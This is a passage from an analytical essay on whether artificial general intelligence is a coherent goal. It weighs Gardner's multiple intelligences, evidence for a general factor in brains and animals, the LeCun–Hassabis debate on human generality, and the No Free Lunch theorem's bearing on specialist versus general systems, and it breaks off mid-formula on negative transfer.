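The 2018 review *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matched more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and found patterns of activity that fitted each. Waterhouse objects that such work only matches existing findings to the intelligences, and does not measure people's brains while they do tasks that call for a particular one. She adds that an earlier paper from the same line of work assigned linguistic intelligence to eight large regions that together make up nearly the whole brain.

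Waterhouse goes too far when she denies that the brain has a separate language network. She relies partly on an analysis of more than 2,000 imaging studies, which found that every region takes part in a variety of tasks. Such analyses usually combine results from many people. The exact position of language regions varies from person to person, so averaging can blur them into neighbouring regions.

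Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional Specificity for High-Level Linguistic Processing in the Human Brain*, avoided this problem by locating the language regions in each person separately. They looked for areas that were more active when the person read sentences than strings of meaningless words. Most of those areas responded little or not at all during arithmetic, memory tasks and music. Some people with severe language loss after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. Language therefore relies on its own brain regions to a considerable extent, even though people use it together with other systems whenever they talk about what they see or plan.

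### The brain's multiple-demand network

The multiple-demand network lies close to the language regions but behaves very differently. It is a set of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active as a task gets harder, across many different kinds of task. The neuroscientist John Duncan, who named the network in *The Multiple-Demand (MD) System of the Primate Brain* (2010), suggests that it helps people break a complex problem into parts and focus on each part in turn.

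The overlap could have been another effect of averaging across people, so Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher looked for it in individual brains (*Broad Domain Generality in Focal Regions of Frontal and Parietal Cortex*, 2013). The same small areas responded more strongly to harder versions of tasks as different as arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distractions.

Brain activity in a region does not show that the region is necessary, because the activity might only reflect effort. Brain injuries provide a better test. *Fluid Intelligence Is Supported by the Multiple-Demand System Not the Language System* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) compared patients with damage in different places. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had worse fluid intelligence. Damage to the language network did not predict this loss, but it did predict trouble producing words.

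This is a serious problem for the idea that the mind consists only of specialised intelligences, but it does not prove that g has a single cause. The multiple-demand network has several regions that may do different jobs, which would fit Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory. Much also still depends on specialised systems. For example, a person with an intact multiple-demand network and a severely damaged language network can reason through a puzzle but may be unable to describe the solution.

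### General factors in other animals

Mice that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly too. Matzel and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, trained 56 mice on five tasks, which included mazes and telling smells apart. One factor accounted for 38% of the variation in how well they learned, a little below the usual share in human tests. Gardner suspects that IQ subtests correlate because they all reward quick answers to linguistic or logical questions, but that cannot explain the correlation in mice.

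Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed many such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*. They concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but warned that a statistical factor is not enough to establish it. A calm or hungry animal might do well at every task that offers food, whatever its intelligence. Researchers need to rule out such causes and to check whether the factor predicts how animals handle new problems in ordinary life.

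Evidence about chimpanzees is divided. Herrmann and colleagues' *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010) found no general factor in chimpanzees, but Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer's *Chimpanzee Intelligence Is Heritable* (2014) found one, and evidence that it was partly heritable. In *Taking a multiple intelligences (MI) perspective* (2017), a commentary published alongside the review by Burkart and her colleagues, Gardner challenged the concept of general intelligence and offered his own theory as an alternative. The mouse results are still hard to reconcile with his theory, because a positive manifold in animals without language or schooling means that human tests and classrooms cannot fully explain the one in humans.

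### What Gardner has written about AI

Gardner has not used his theory to argue that AGI is impossible or meaningless. In his essay *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (2026), he restates the theory and refers to "the very real likelihood of AGI". He sets a higher standard for AGI than is usual, describing it as computing systems smarter than human beings, and perhaps smarter than all of humanity together.

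In his preface to the 2026 reissue of *Frames of Mind*, Gardner puts the burden of proof on people who deny that large language models understand, according to Big Think's *Who owns intelligence?* He also thinks these models already demonstrate at least four of his eight intelligences, namely musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic and naturalist. The selection is odd because language and mathematics are more obvious candidates, though he may have taken them for granted. Bodily-kinesthetic intelligence is the hardest to accept, because a model that can describe how to return a tennis serve has not shown that it could control an arm.

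Gardner also has a separate list of five "minds" that he thinks education should develop. In *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, Gardner (2025) writes that AI appears to surpass people at three of them: mastering a discipline, synthesising information from many sources and creating new ideas. He wants the other two, respecting others and handling ethical dilemmas, to stay with humans. Although he expects machines to treat people respectfully and sometimes to give wiser ethical guidance than most people could, he believes that humans should not hand over responsibility for their species and planet.

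The 2026 essay also acknowledges that Gardner found his own theory of little use when he wrote his intellectual autobiography. He decided that his main strength was synthesis, which is not one of the eight intelligences, and he could find almost no rigorous research on it. Synthesis seems to involve choosing and combining what other abilities supply, and a list of separate abilities can easily leave that out. The omission would matter for a machine as well, because a system might pass a test for each intelligence and still fail at a long project that needed several of them together.

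### From several intelligences to AGI

Even if Gardner is right that humans have eight independent intelligences, it does not follow that AGI is incoherent. That conclusion also requires that any goal covering several abilities have one ability underneath them all, and the decathlon is one of many counterexamples. Sprinting and throwing the discus require rather different bodies, and people can reasonably disagree about how many points each result deserves, but an athlete can compete in all ten events and a judge can record the results.

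Goldfeder and colleagues ask that a definition of AGI be consistent, feasible and open to assessment. Requiring human-level performance in eight independent abilities involves no contradiction. It also looks feasible in principle, because Gardner holds that every normal person has all eight to some degree, so at least one kind of physical system can combine them. The requirement is weakest on assessment, because there are still no standard tests of the eight intelligences in people, let alone in machines. A developer who adopted Gardner's list would have to create the tests.

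Independence would, however, change what "human-level" means. Suppose a machine must reach the human average in all eight abilities. If the abilities are independent and half of all people are above average in each, only one person in 256 is above average in all of them, since (½)⁸ = 1/256. If every pair of abilities instead correlates at 0.5 and scores follow the usual bell curve, the proportion is one in nine. In either case most people would fail a test meant to represent the ordinary human level, and more would fail if the abilities were more independent. A lower threshold for each ability would bring the standard closer to a typical person.

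Gardner's theory therefore matters mainly for scoring. If abilities are independent, a single total hides a lot, because an evaluator could not infer spatial or social skill from strong results in language. The evaluator would have to test each ability separately and decide how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If abilities are correlated, fewer tests would be enough. Studies of people cannot settle whether abilities are correlated in machines.

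A critic can still object that calling a mere list of abilities "general intelligence" makes it sound like one natural thing. This objection is fair against anyone who thinks of AGI as a single substance that a machine either has or lacks. It is weaker against a definition based on the range of tasks a system can do, since those tasks need no common essence. Whoever writes such a definition must still choose the range. Someone who wants a machine to replace office workers may leave out bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, while Mark Gubrud's original definition, which covered industry and battle, would make it hard to leave out. Gardner's theory gives no grounds for preferring either choice.

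Gardner limits his list to abilities that are universal among humans and does not claim that it covers every possible kind of intelligence. He notes that rats, birds and computers rely more on other kinds of computational capacities. A machine that matched people in all eight intelligences would show only that it was as broad as a human across the abilities humans share.

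## Is human intelligence too specialised to be called general?

Yann LeCun objects to the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence evolved for a small set of problems and copes badly with the rest. He would still call it specialised even if a single mechanism lay behind all human thinking. He is right that no human could learn to do everything. But his most sweeping arguments apply equally to every machine anyone could build, so they do not show that humans are narrow compared with other systems.

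### The case for specialisation

The strength of LeCun's claim has varied. In 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human intelligence is "nothing like general, it's very, very specialized", as excerpted in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said only that human intelligence was "actually quite specialized" and called AGI "kind of a misnomer". In December 2025 he said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", as The Decoder reported.

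LeCun argues from evolution. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes human intelligence as whatever abilities helped the species survive. Goldfeder and colleagues develop this point, arguing that people adapt extremely well to the kinds of task that mattered to their ancestors but cannot reach a high level at many others, such as echolocation, which bats do far better.

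LeCun then lists tasks that people do badly. At a summit in India in February 2026, he named route planning, chess and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Finally, he argues that people still feel their intelligence is general because they judge its range by the problems they can think of, and they cannot think of the problems outside it. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) quotes him making this point as a tautology, that the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine.

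The evolutionary premise is sound, but it does not set a limit by itself, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can serve others. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so human brains cannot have evolved for reading, yet most children learn to read when taught. LeCun could answer that people designed scripts to suit the eyes and brains they already had. Echolocation is harder to explain this way. Some blind people have taught themselves to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but they learned a skill their ancestors had little use for.

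### Chess, route planning and Moravec's paradox

LeCun's favourite example is chess. He told Manyika that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat them at it. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

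On the podcast, LeCun attributed the weakness to limits on people's memory and on how fast they can explore a tree of possible moves. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means considering up to 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. IBM's Deep Blue could examine roughly 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined them all in about nine seconds. A grandmaster has to choose a few promising lines to examine.

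This shows that people are poor at exhaustive search, but it is much weaker evidence about how many things they can do or learn. The gadget is better at chess and useless at nearly everything else. If a system counted as general only when no specialised device could beat it at anything, even a machine that outperformed humans at every task would no longer count as general once someone built a better chess computer.

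The travelling salesman problem is a more revealing example. The aim is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. Computers are far better than people at large versions, but when the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people small versions in 1996, drawn as dots on paper, most of them found tours close to the shortest. Few people could do as well from a table of the distances between the cities, although the problem is the same. People seem to do well with the drawing because they can see the layout, which supports LeCun's view that human ability depends heavily on how a problem is presented.

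Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could do advanced calculations long before a robot could walk across a cluttered room. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning developed recently. LeCun often makes the same point using cats, as when he said in India that no robot could yet do what a cat can do.

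Moravec's paradox is good evidence that human effort is a misleading measure of how hard a problem is. Someone who thinks chess is the peak of intelligence and walking is trivial has confused what is difficult for people with what is difficult in general. The paradox also shows that evolution favoured some human abilities over others, but not that people lack the less favoured ones. People do learn calculus, for example, though slowly and with many mistakes.

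LeCun himself has supplied evidence that people can learn a wide range of tasks. In his 2024 lecture, Currin reports, he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He meant to show how far machines lagged behind, but the example also shows people quickly learning a task that evolution did not directly prepare them for. Driving does draw on eyesight, coordination and a feel for moving objects, which all evolved long before cars. How far people can go without relying on such abilities is a harder question, and LeCun has tried to answer it with mathematics.

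### Counting the functions a brain could compute

LeCun's counting argument starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres running from each eye to the brain. For simplicity, suppose that each fibre is either on or off at any moment. A visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is then a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of on and off fibres. Such a rule is called a Boolean function. LeCun asks how many of these functions exist and how many a brain could compute.

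A tiny eye makes the arithmetic easier. With two fibres there are four possible patterns: both off, both on, and two with only one of them on. A function has to answer yes or no to each of the four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. With three fibres there are eight patterns and 2⁸ = 256 functions. In general, n fibres allow 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) functions. For a million fibres this gives

2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(10^301030)

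In December 2025 LeCun compared this with an estimate for the brain. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and allowed 32 bits to describe each one, so a complete description of the brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. That many bits can be arranged in 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, so brains of this kind can compute at most that many different functions, a vanishingly small fraction of 2^(10^301030). LeCun concluded that humans are "ridiculously" specialised, a word he had used with Fridman in 2019.

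The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion does not depend on the details. If each synapse needed a thousand bits, the brain's exponent would be 10¹⁷ instead of 3.2 × 10¹⁵, which is still negligible compared with 10^301030.

The same calculation would also rule out every other system as general. A system that could compute any function of n binary inputs would need enough memory to store a separate answer for each of the 2ⁿ input patterns, because most functions can't be described more briefly. It would run out of memory long before it had a million inputs. The table uses small square images, in which every pixel is black or white, instead of the optic nerve.

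| Picture | Inputs | Bits needed to store any function | Could it be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 4 | 16 | Easily |
| 7 × 7 pixels | 49 | About 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | Within LeCun's estimate for the brain |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 64 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Thousands of times too much for the brain |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 289 | About 10⁸⁷ | Not with one bit for every atom in the observable universe |
| Optic nerve | 1,000,000 | About 10^301030 | Not by any physical system |

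A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe still could not represent every yes-or-no question about a picture smaller than most screen icons. This counting argument shows that no finite system, human or otherwise, could learn everything, but nobody in the dispute needs to claim that one could. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the brain can learn only a tiny fraction of possible problems, yet the fraction would be just as tiny for the adaptable machines they propose to build.

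The fraction is also no use for comparing systems. Suppose one device has a thousand bits of memory and another has the 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits that LeCun estimates for the human brain. The second can represent vastly more functions, but both fractions are so close to zero that the difference disappears. Comparing the raw totals does not help much either, because memory limits how many tasks a system could learn but does not determine how many it learns. A shelf of large hard disks cannot recognise a cat, although it can hold the same 400 terabytes and be in as many different states as LeCun allows the brain.

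The count also gives every function equal weight, though almost none correspond to anything a person or machine would want to do. A typical function labels images yes or no as if at random. No learner, however intelligent, could predict the answer for a new image from earlier ones, because the answers follow no pattern. LeCun knows that most of the functions look random, and he treats this as part of the human limitation. It would be a specifically human limitation only if some other learner could find order in them.

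### Problems that nobody can imagine

LeCun's claim about blind spots would be more worrying if the world contained a lot of order that people cannot perceive. He gave Fridman the example of a gas. People describe a gas by a few quantities, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, which give only a tiny part of the information needed to specify the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy. LeCun thinks it is quite possible that the molecules' motion has a strong structure that humans are "just not wired to perceive".

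This may be so, but the example does not show that humans are unusually limited. Any system small enough to fit in a laboratory would also have to ignore most of the molecules. LeCun told Manyika that finding the information useful for prediction and discarding the rest is at the root of intelligence, and he used the same gas to illustrate this. If an intelligent system ought to ignore the molecules, the fact that people do so is hardly evidence that their intelligence is limited.

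Problems that humans cannot imagine are hard to argue about because nobody can give an example. Things that humans cannot perceive come close. People cannot see ultraviolet light, which bees use to find flowers, and no human sense detects radio waves. Scientists discovered both, built instruments for them and now study them routinely. Humans can therefore understand some things they cannot perceive, although the lack of perception may delay that understanding by thousands of years.

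LeCun's view would have better support if other systems reliably solved a kind of problem that humans could not learn to solve or understand, even with instruments, explanations and plenty of time. Computers already find answers that no unaided person could, but people usually understand the method and lack only the speed, as with chess. The case for large human blind spots would be much stronger if machines began to succeed at many tasks by methods that no expert could understand.

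### Scrambled pixels and the flexible brain

LeCun also described to Fridman a thought experiment in which someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres into a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would arrive at widely separated places in the visual cortex. LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to nearby cells, so they are suited to comparing neighbouring points, but after the shuffle nearby cells would receive signals from unrelated parts of the scene.

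Nobody has tried this. Three kinds of experiment show how well the brain copes with less drastic changes.

The most striking case is an experiment on newborn ferrets by Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group removed the usual destinations of some nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the ear's signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex began to receive visual signals. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the area developed a map of the visual field.

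In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that such animals could use this cortex to see. The researchers had rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only to the normal side. When a light later appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired side, though they could not make out stripes as fine as they could with the normal side.

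**Inverting goggles** turn everything the wearer sees upside down. The American psychologist George Stratton wore an inverting lens for eight days in the 1890s and learned to move about and handle objects with little trouble. In a 1999 study by David Linden and colleagues, four people wore inverting goggles for up to ten days and soon acted normally, but the world never came to look upright to them, although people often say that it eventually does.

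**Sensory substitution** delivers information normally received by one sense through another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which pressed a coarse version of a camera image onto the sitter's skin. Blind people who practised with it learned to recognise ordinary objects. They did best when they could move the camera themselves, and some then felt that the objects were in front of them rather than on their backs.

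These experiments count against the idea that each part of the brain can do only the job it evolved for. A ferret's auditory cortex can learn to process images, and a person's sense of touch can do a little of what the eyes do. But none of them rebuts LeCun's argument, because neighbouring points in the image stay neighbours in all of them. The fibres that grew into the ferrets' auditory relay kept roughly the same order as in the eye. Inverting a picture keeps its neighbouring points together. The vibrating points formed a grid, like the camera's pixels.

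LeCun is probably right about the shuffled nerve. In normal development, chemical signals guide the fibres to roughly the right place, and the brain then refines the map by relying on neighbouring fibres' tendency to be active together. This refinement works over short distances, so it could correct small errors but probably could not reassemble a picture whose points were scattered across the whole visual cortex. Rewiring may impair vision even when the fibres stay in order, since the ferrets saw less sharply through the cortex meant for hearing.

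A machine need not have this weakness. If every unit in a neural network connects to every pixel from the start, the network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it learns shuffled images exactly as well as ordinary ones. But it learns ordinary images less efficiently than the convolutional networks that LeCun helped to invent. Those networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and the brain relies on a similar assumption.

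A learner could also recover the lost order. Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed how in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007). They took images whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same unknown way and measured how strongly the brightness of each pair of pixels was correlated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the correlations reveal which pixels were originally close together. About a thousand images were enough to work out the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels. The visual cortex probably could not do this by itself, but people worked out how and wrote a program that does it.

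The thought experiment identifies a real specialisation, because human vision relies on the fact that things close together in space tend to be related. But this is true of nearly every physical environment, so a learner that depends on it loses little ability to handle what it is likely to encounter. An organism that could see only its own species' food would be specialised in a much narrower sense, and LeCun's use of the word does not distinguish the two.

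### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis answered LeCun in December 2025 by distinguishing general from universal intelligence. He called human brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows a list of rules while reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, and it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Alan Turing modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In principle, a patient person with enough paper can therefore carry out any calculation a computer can.

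LeCun granted this in his reply to Hassabis, but said that efficiency matters as well as theoretical power. For most problems, a person with pen and paper would be hopelessly slow. For example, someone assessing one chess position a minute by hand would need about 380 years without a break to get through the 200 million that Deep Blue could examine in a second. LeCun compared the brain to a shallow neural network, which can in theory approximate any function but would need an impractical number of units for most interesting ones.

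LeCun has the better argument on this point. Even a home computer from the 1980s can imitate a Turing machine if we ignore its limited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Following rules is also different from learning. A clerk could carry out the steps of a chess program without learning anything about chess, and somebody else would have to write the program first. Hassabis's claim about what brains could learn therefore needs more support than their ability to carry out any computation.

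So neither side's theoretical arguments distinguish humans from other systems. Almost any programmable machine meets Hassabis's standard if we ignore its limits, and no finite system could meet the standard that LeCun's counting argument relies on.

Hassabis's remark about the origins of chess is more persuasive. He wrote that it was amazing that humans could have invented chess at all, along with the rest of modern civilisation "from science to 747s". Carlsen may not play perfectly, because his memory and time to decide are limited, but he plays with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about the range of things people can actually do and learn, and it doesn't depend on assuming unlimited memory.

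Goldfeder and colleagues object that people define generality in human terms and then treat humanity as the model of it. This circularity is a problem if the evidence is chess, a game people invented for themselves. The objection is weaker if the evidence is science and engineering. Nobody designed atoms or the flow of air over a wing to suit human minds, and understanding them did not help anyone survive on the savannah. A critic can still say that scientists study the parts of nature they can understand and leave the rest alone. That must be partly true, but those parts range from the inside of the atom to distant galaxies, and it would be strange for a mind that could learn only survival skills to understand so much.

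Hassabis passes over the fact that no single person could design and build a 747. It took thousands of specialists, who relied on books, computers and several centuries of other people's discoveries. The aeroplane is better evidence of what humans can do together than of the range of any one of them. A developer who wants to match "human intelligence" has to decide whether that means one educated adult or a whole society.

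### What remains once the words are agreed

LeCun told Hassabis that their disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". His other statements support this reading. He told Manyika there was no question in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. A commenter in the online discussion *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* points out that this would meet most people's definition of AGI.

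LeCun also told Manyika that no system could solve every problem in the world and that any system therefore "has to be specialized". If every possible system is specialised, calling humans specialised, as he prefers to, doesn't distinguish them from other systems. The word is informative only when used to compare how specialised different systems are, and LeCun seems to accept such comparisons. In 2019 he had started to say that humans were "only slightly more general than" something else when Fridman interrupted him.

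Part of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is factual and would remain even if they agreed on terms. It concerns how far human learning extends beyond the physical and social tasks that evolution favoured, and how it compares with the learning of other animals and machines. Chess does not settle this, because it measures how well people do one thing. A better test would give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems, including some whose structure had nothing to do with space, objects or other people, and compare how much practice each needed. LeCun would expect people to fall sharply behind on those unrelated problems. If people were only somewhat slower to learn them, Hassabis would be closer to the truth.

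Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about which limits to count. Few people can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but most adults could do it in under an hour with pencil and paper, and at once with a computer. Hassabis gives his imaginary learner as much time and memory as it needs, while LeCun insists on realistic amounts. LeCun's choice makes more sense for someone who wants to build a useful machine, because real machines have to finish on time and their electricity costs money. Anyone who says that a system can learn a task should therefore also say how long it takes and what tools it may use.

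They could also agree on all of this and still want different machines. People are physical systems and have human breadth, so LeCun's argument gives no reason to think a machine can't match it. He and his co-authors think that goal is too modest, because there are many valuable tasks that humans cannot do at all. Aiming beyond human breadth brings back the difficulty that the counting argument exposed, because no machine could do everything outside the human range either. Somebody still has to decide which of those tasks are worth learning.

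## Do specialised systems beat general ones?

Even if a machine can match the breadth of human ability, the money and electricity needed to build it might achieve more in specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), argue that a system built for one task will usually do it better than a system built for many. They cite a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, and evidence from engineering. The theorem gives specialists no advantage over generalists. The engineering evidence favours specialists for some tasks, but in medicine and competitive programming general-purpose models have matched or outperformed several systems built for the job.

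### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The no free lunch theorem has one form for learning and another for search. In the learning form, an algorithm is given the right answers for some cases and must predict the rest. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, given any two learning algorithms, each predicts unseen cases better than the other on, loosely speaking, the same number of problems.

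A case with three mushrooms is small enough to prove in full. Each mushroom is either edible or not. A function is a complete list of right answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. The learner finds out whether mushrooms A and B are edible and must guess whether C is.

| Answers for A and B | Functions that fit | What they imply for C |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no | One yes, one no |
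| Yes, no | Yes-no-yes and yes-no-no | One yes, one no |
| No, yes | No-yes-yes and no-yes-no | One yes, one no |
| No, no | No-no-yes and no-no-no | One yes, one no |

Any guess is right for exactly one of the two remaining functions. This holds in every row, so every learner is right for exactly four of the eight functions, an average of 50%. A learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that always answers yes. The average stays at 50% with more mushrooms, because exactly half of the functions that fit the answers so far give yes for any mushroom the learner has not seen.

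Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version in which someone predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three and three mistakes in the last.

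The search form covers algorithms that look for the best of many options by inspecting one at a time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm that always moves uphill finds peaks no faster, on average, than one that always moves downhill. The reasoning resembles that of the mushroom case. If each of three closed boxes may or may not hold a coin, whichever box a searcher opens next will hold one in half of the arrangements that fit what the searcher has already seen.

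### The assumption behind the theorem

Both proofs depend on counting every possible problem equally. In the mushroom case, C is then equally likely to be edible or not, whatever the learner found out about A and B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible.

A small change to the weights breaks the tie. Suppose the two functions that give all three mushrooms the same answer are each three times as likely as any of the other six. When the first two answers match, a learner that predicts the third will match them is right three times out of four. When they differ, it can only guess, so it averages 67% overall. A learner that predicts a different third answer after two matching ones averages 33%.

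Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average over problems as a tool for proving other results. He never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed, and he adds that merely knowing they are not does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. His favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several algorithms on data held back from training and picks the most accurate. Hardly any scientist would pick the least accurate instead, but nobody can prove that picking the most accurate works better without some assumption about the problems.

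Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform average before he can call all algorithms equivalent. Without relying on that average, they keep the weaker claim that every learning algorithm does badly in some situation where another would do well. Every algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns over others, and succeeds only where that bias suits the problem.

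The theorem doesn't favour specialists, because a learner designed for one kind of problem also averages 50% over all eight mushroom functions. It implies that a successful learner must suit a particular class of problems, but that class may be narrow or enormous. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes from the theorem that any claim to general learning presupposes some range of tasks. This is a good reason to state the range, but it doesn't show that the range has to be small.

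Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. The best-known such definition, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, averages performance across environments but gives simpler ones more weight. Because this average is not uniform, the theorem does not imply that all agents score the same on it.

### Are real problems alike?

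A general learner needs real problems to have something in common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that they do, because real data are compressible. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a typical random string takes a program about as long as the string itself. The chance that a random string of zeros and ones can be shortened by 21 or more digits is at most about one in a million. Almost all the problems in the theorem's uniform average, like almost all the functions in LeCun's count, therefore have no pattern to learn.

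To test whether one learner's bias could suit many kinds of data, the researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks on these images. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but this didn't help here because the order of the columns was meaningless. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a general bias towards simple solutions.

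They found a similar bias toward simplicity in language models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as the formulas needed to generate them got longer. Even untrained models with random settings tended to produce repetitive sequences. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that an ordinary language model trained on text can forecast series of measurements about as well as models built for forecasting.

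Choosing the right specialist can also be part of a general method. Goldblum and colleagues consider a program that tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's score would overstate its true accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points. Such a program would contain many specialised methods but could handle any problem that suited one of them.

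The shared structure may partly reflect human choices. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that datasets are simple because of how people classify the world and decide what to measure, rather than because the world itself is simple. If so, success across many datasets is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has turned into data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that people and machines often learn well despite the theorem, and examines which inductive bias would explain their success on new problems. That question remains open, but a developer who wants a system for human purposes doesn't need the answer, because only the problems that matter to people have to share structure.

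### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, which makes it a different claim. They write that a system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the share for each task approaches zero. Wolpert and Macready counted only how many distinct options an algorithm inspects, not how long it runs, so a learner with unlimited energy would still average 50% on the mushrooms.

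The energy argument is sound for infinitely many unrelated tasks, but for a finite list it depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose that learning any one task from scratch takes 100 units of energy, of which 90 go on skills that all the tasks need, such as understanding language, and 10 on the task itself. Training ten separate specialists would take 1,000 units, while training a single system that learned the shared skills once would take 190. Someone who needed only one task would still use less energy by training a specialist, which would take 100 units. If the tasks had nothing in common, a single system would save no energy.

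The same paper makes a related argument about planning, which is much of what people mean by "doing anything". Some planning problems take impractically long to solve in the worst case, and a specialised system can avoid those cases by handling only problems whose structure makes them easier. But a general planner can exploit the same structure when it is present, so this is an argument against requiring AGI to solve every planning problem, which a definition need not do.

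### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the paper's main example of a successful specialist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a 3D shape, and biologists had spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. In an international contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the protein backbone with a median error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large. DeepMind's engineers had designed the network around facts about proteins. For example, if two positions in a family of related proteins tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape.

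This proves that a specialist can be extremely good, but AlphaFold's rivals in the contest were also specialists in protein folding. No one had given a general system the same data and computing power. Within molecular biology, a broader system has since beaten narrower ones. AlphaFold 3, the next major version, released in 2024, covers DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and its network has fewer components specific to proteins. Its developers reported that it predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than tools dedicated to that task.

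Goldfeder and colleagues write that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They are probably right about this pair, because the tasks have little in common and each takes a lot of learning. They allow an exception for a single system with specialised parts, and many of today's general systems are built this way.

### When tasks interfere

Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that all the tasks share, so a change that helps with one task may harm another.

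A simple model shows when this outweighs the benefits of sharing. Suppose that each of two tasks depends on one unknown number, and that the learner has a noisy estimate of each. If it keeps the tasks separate, its expected squared error on each is the variance of the noise, σ². If it uses the average of the two estimates for both tasks, half of the noise variance cancels out, but the average is off target by half the gap d between the true numbers:

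error with sharing = σ²/2 + (d/2)²

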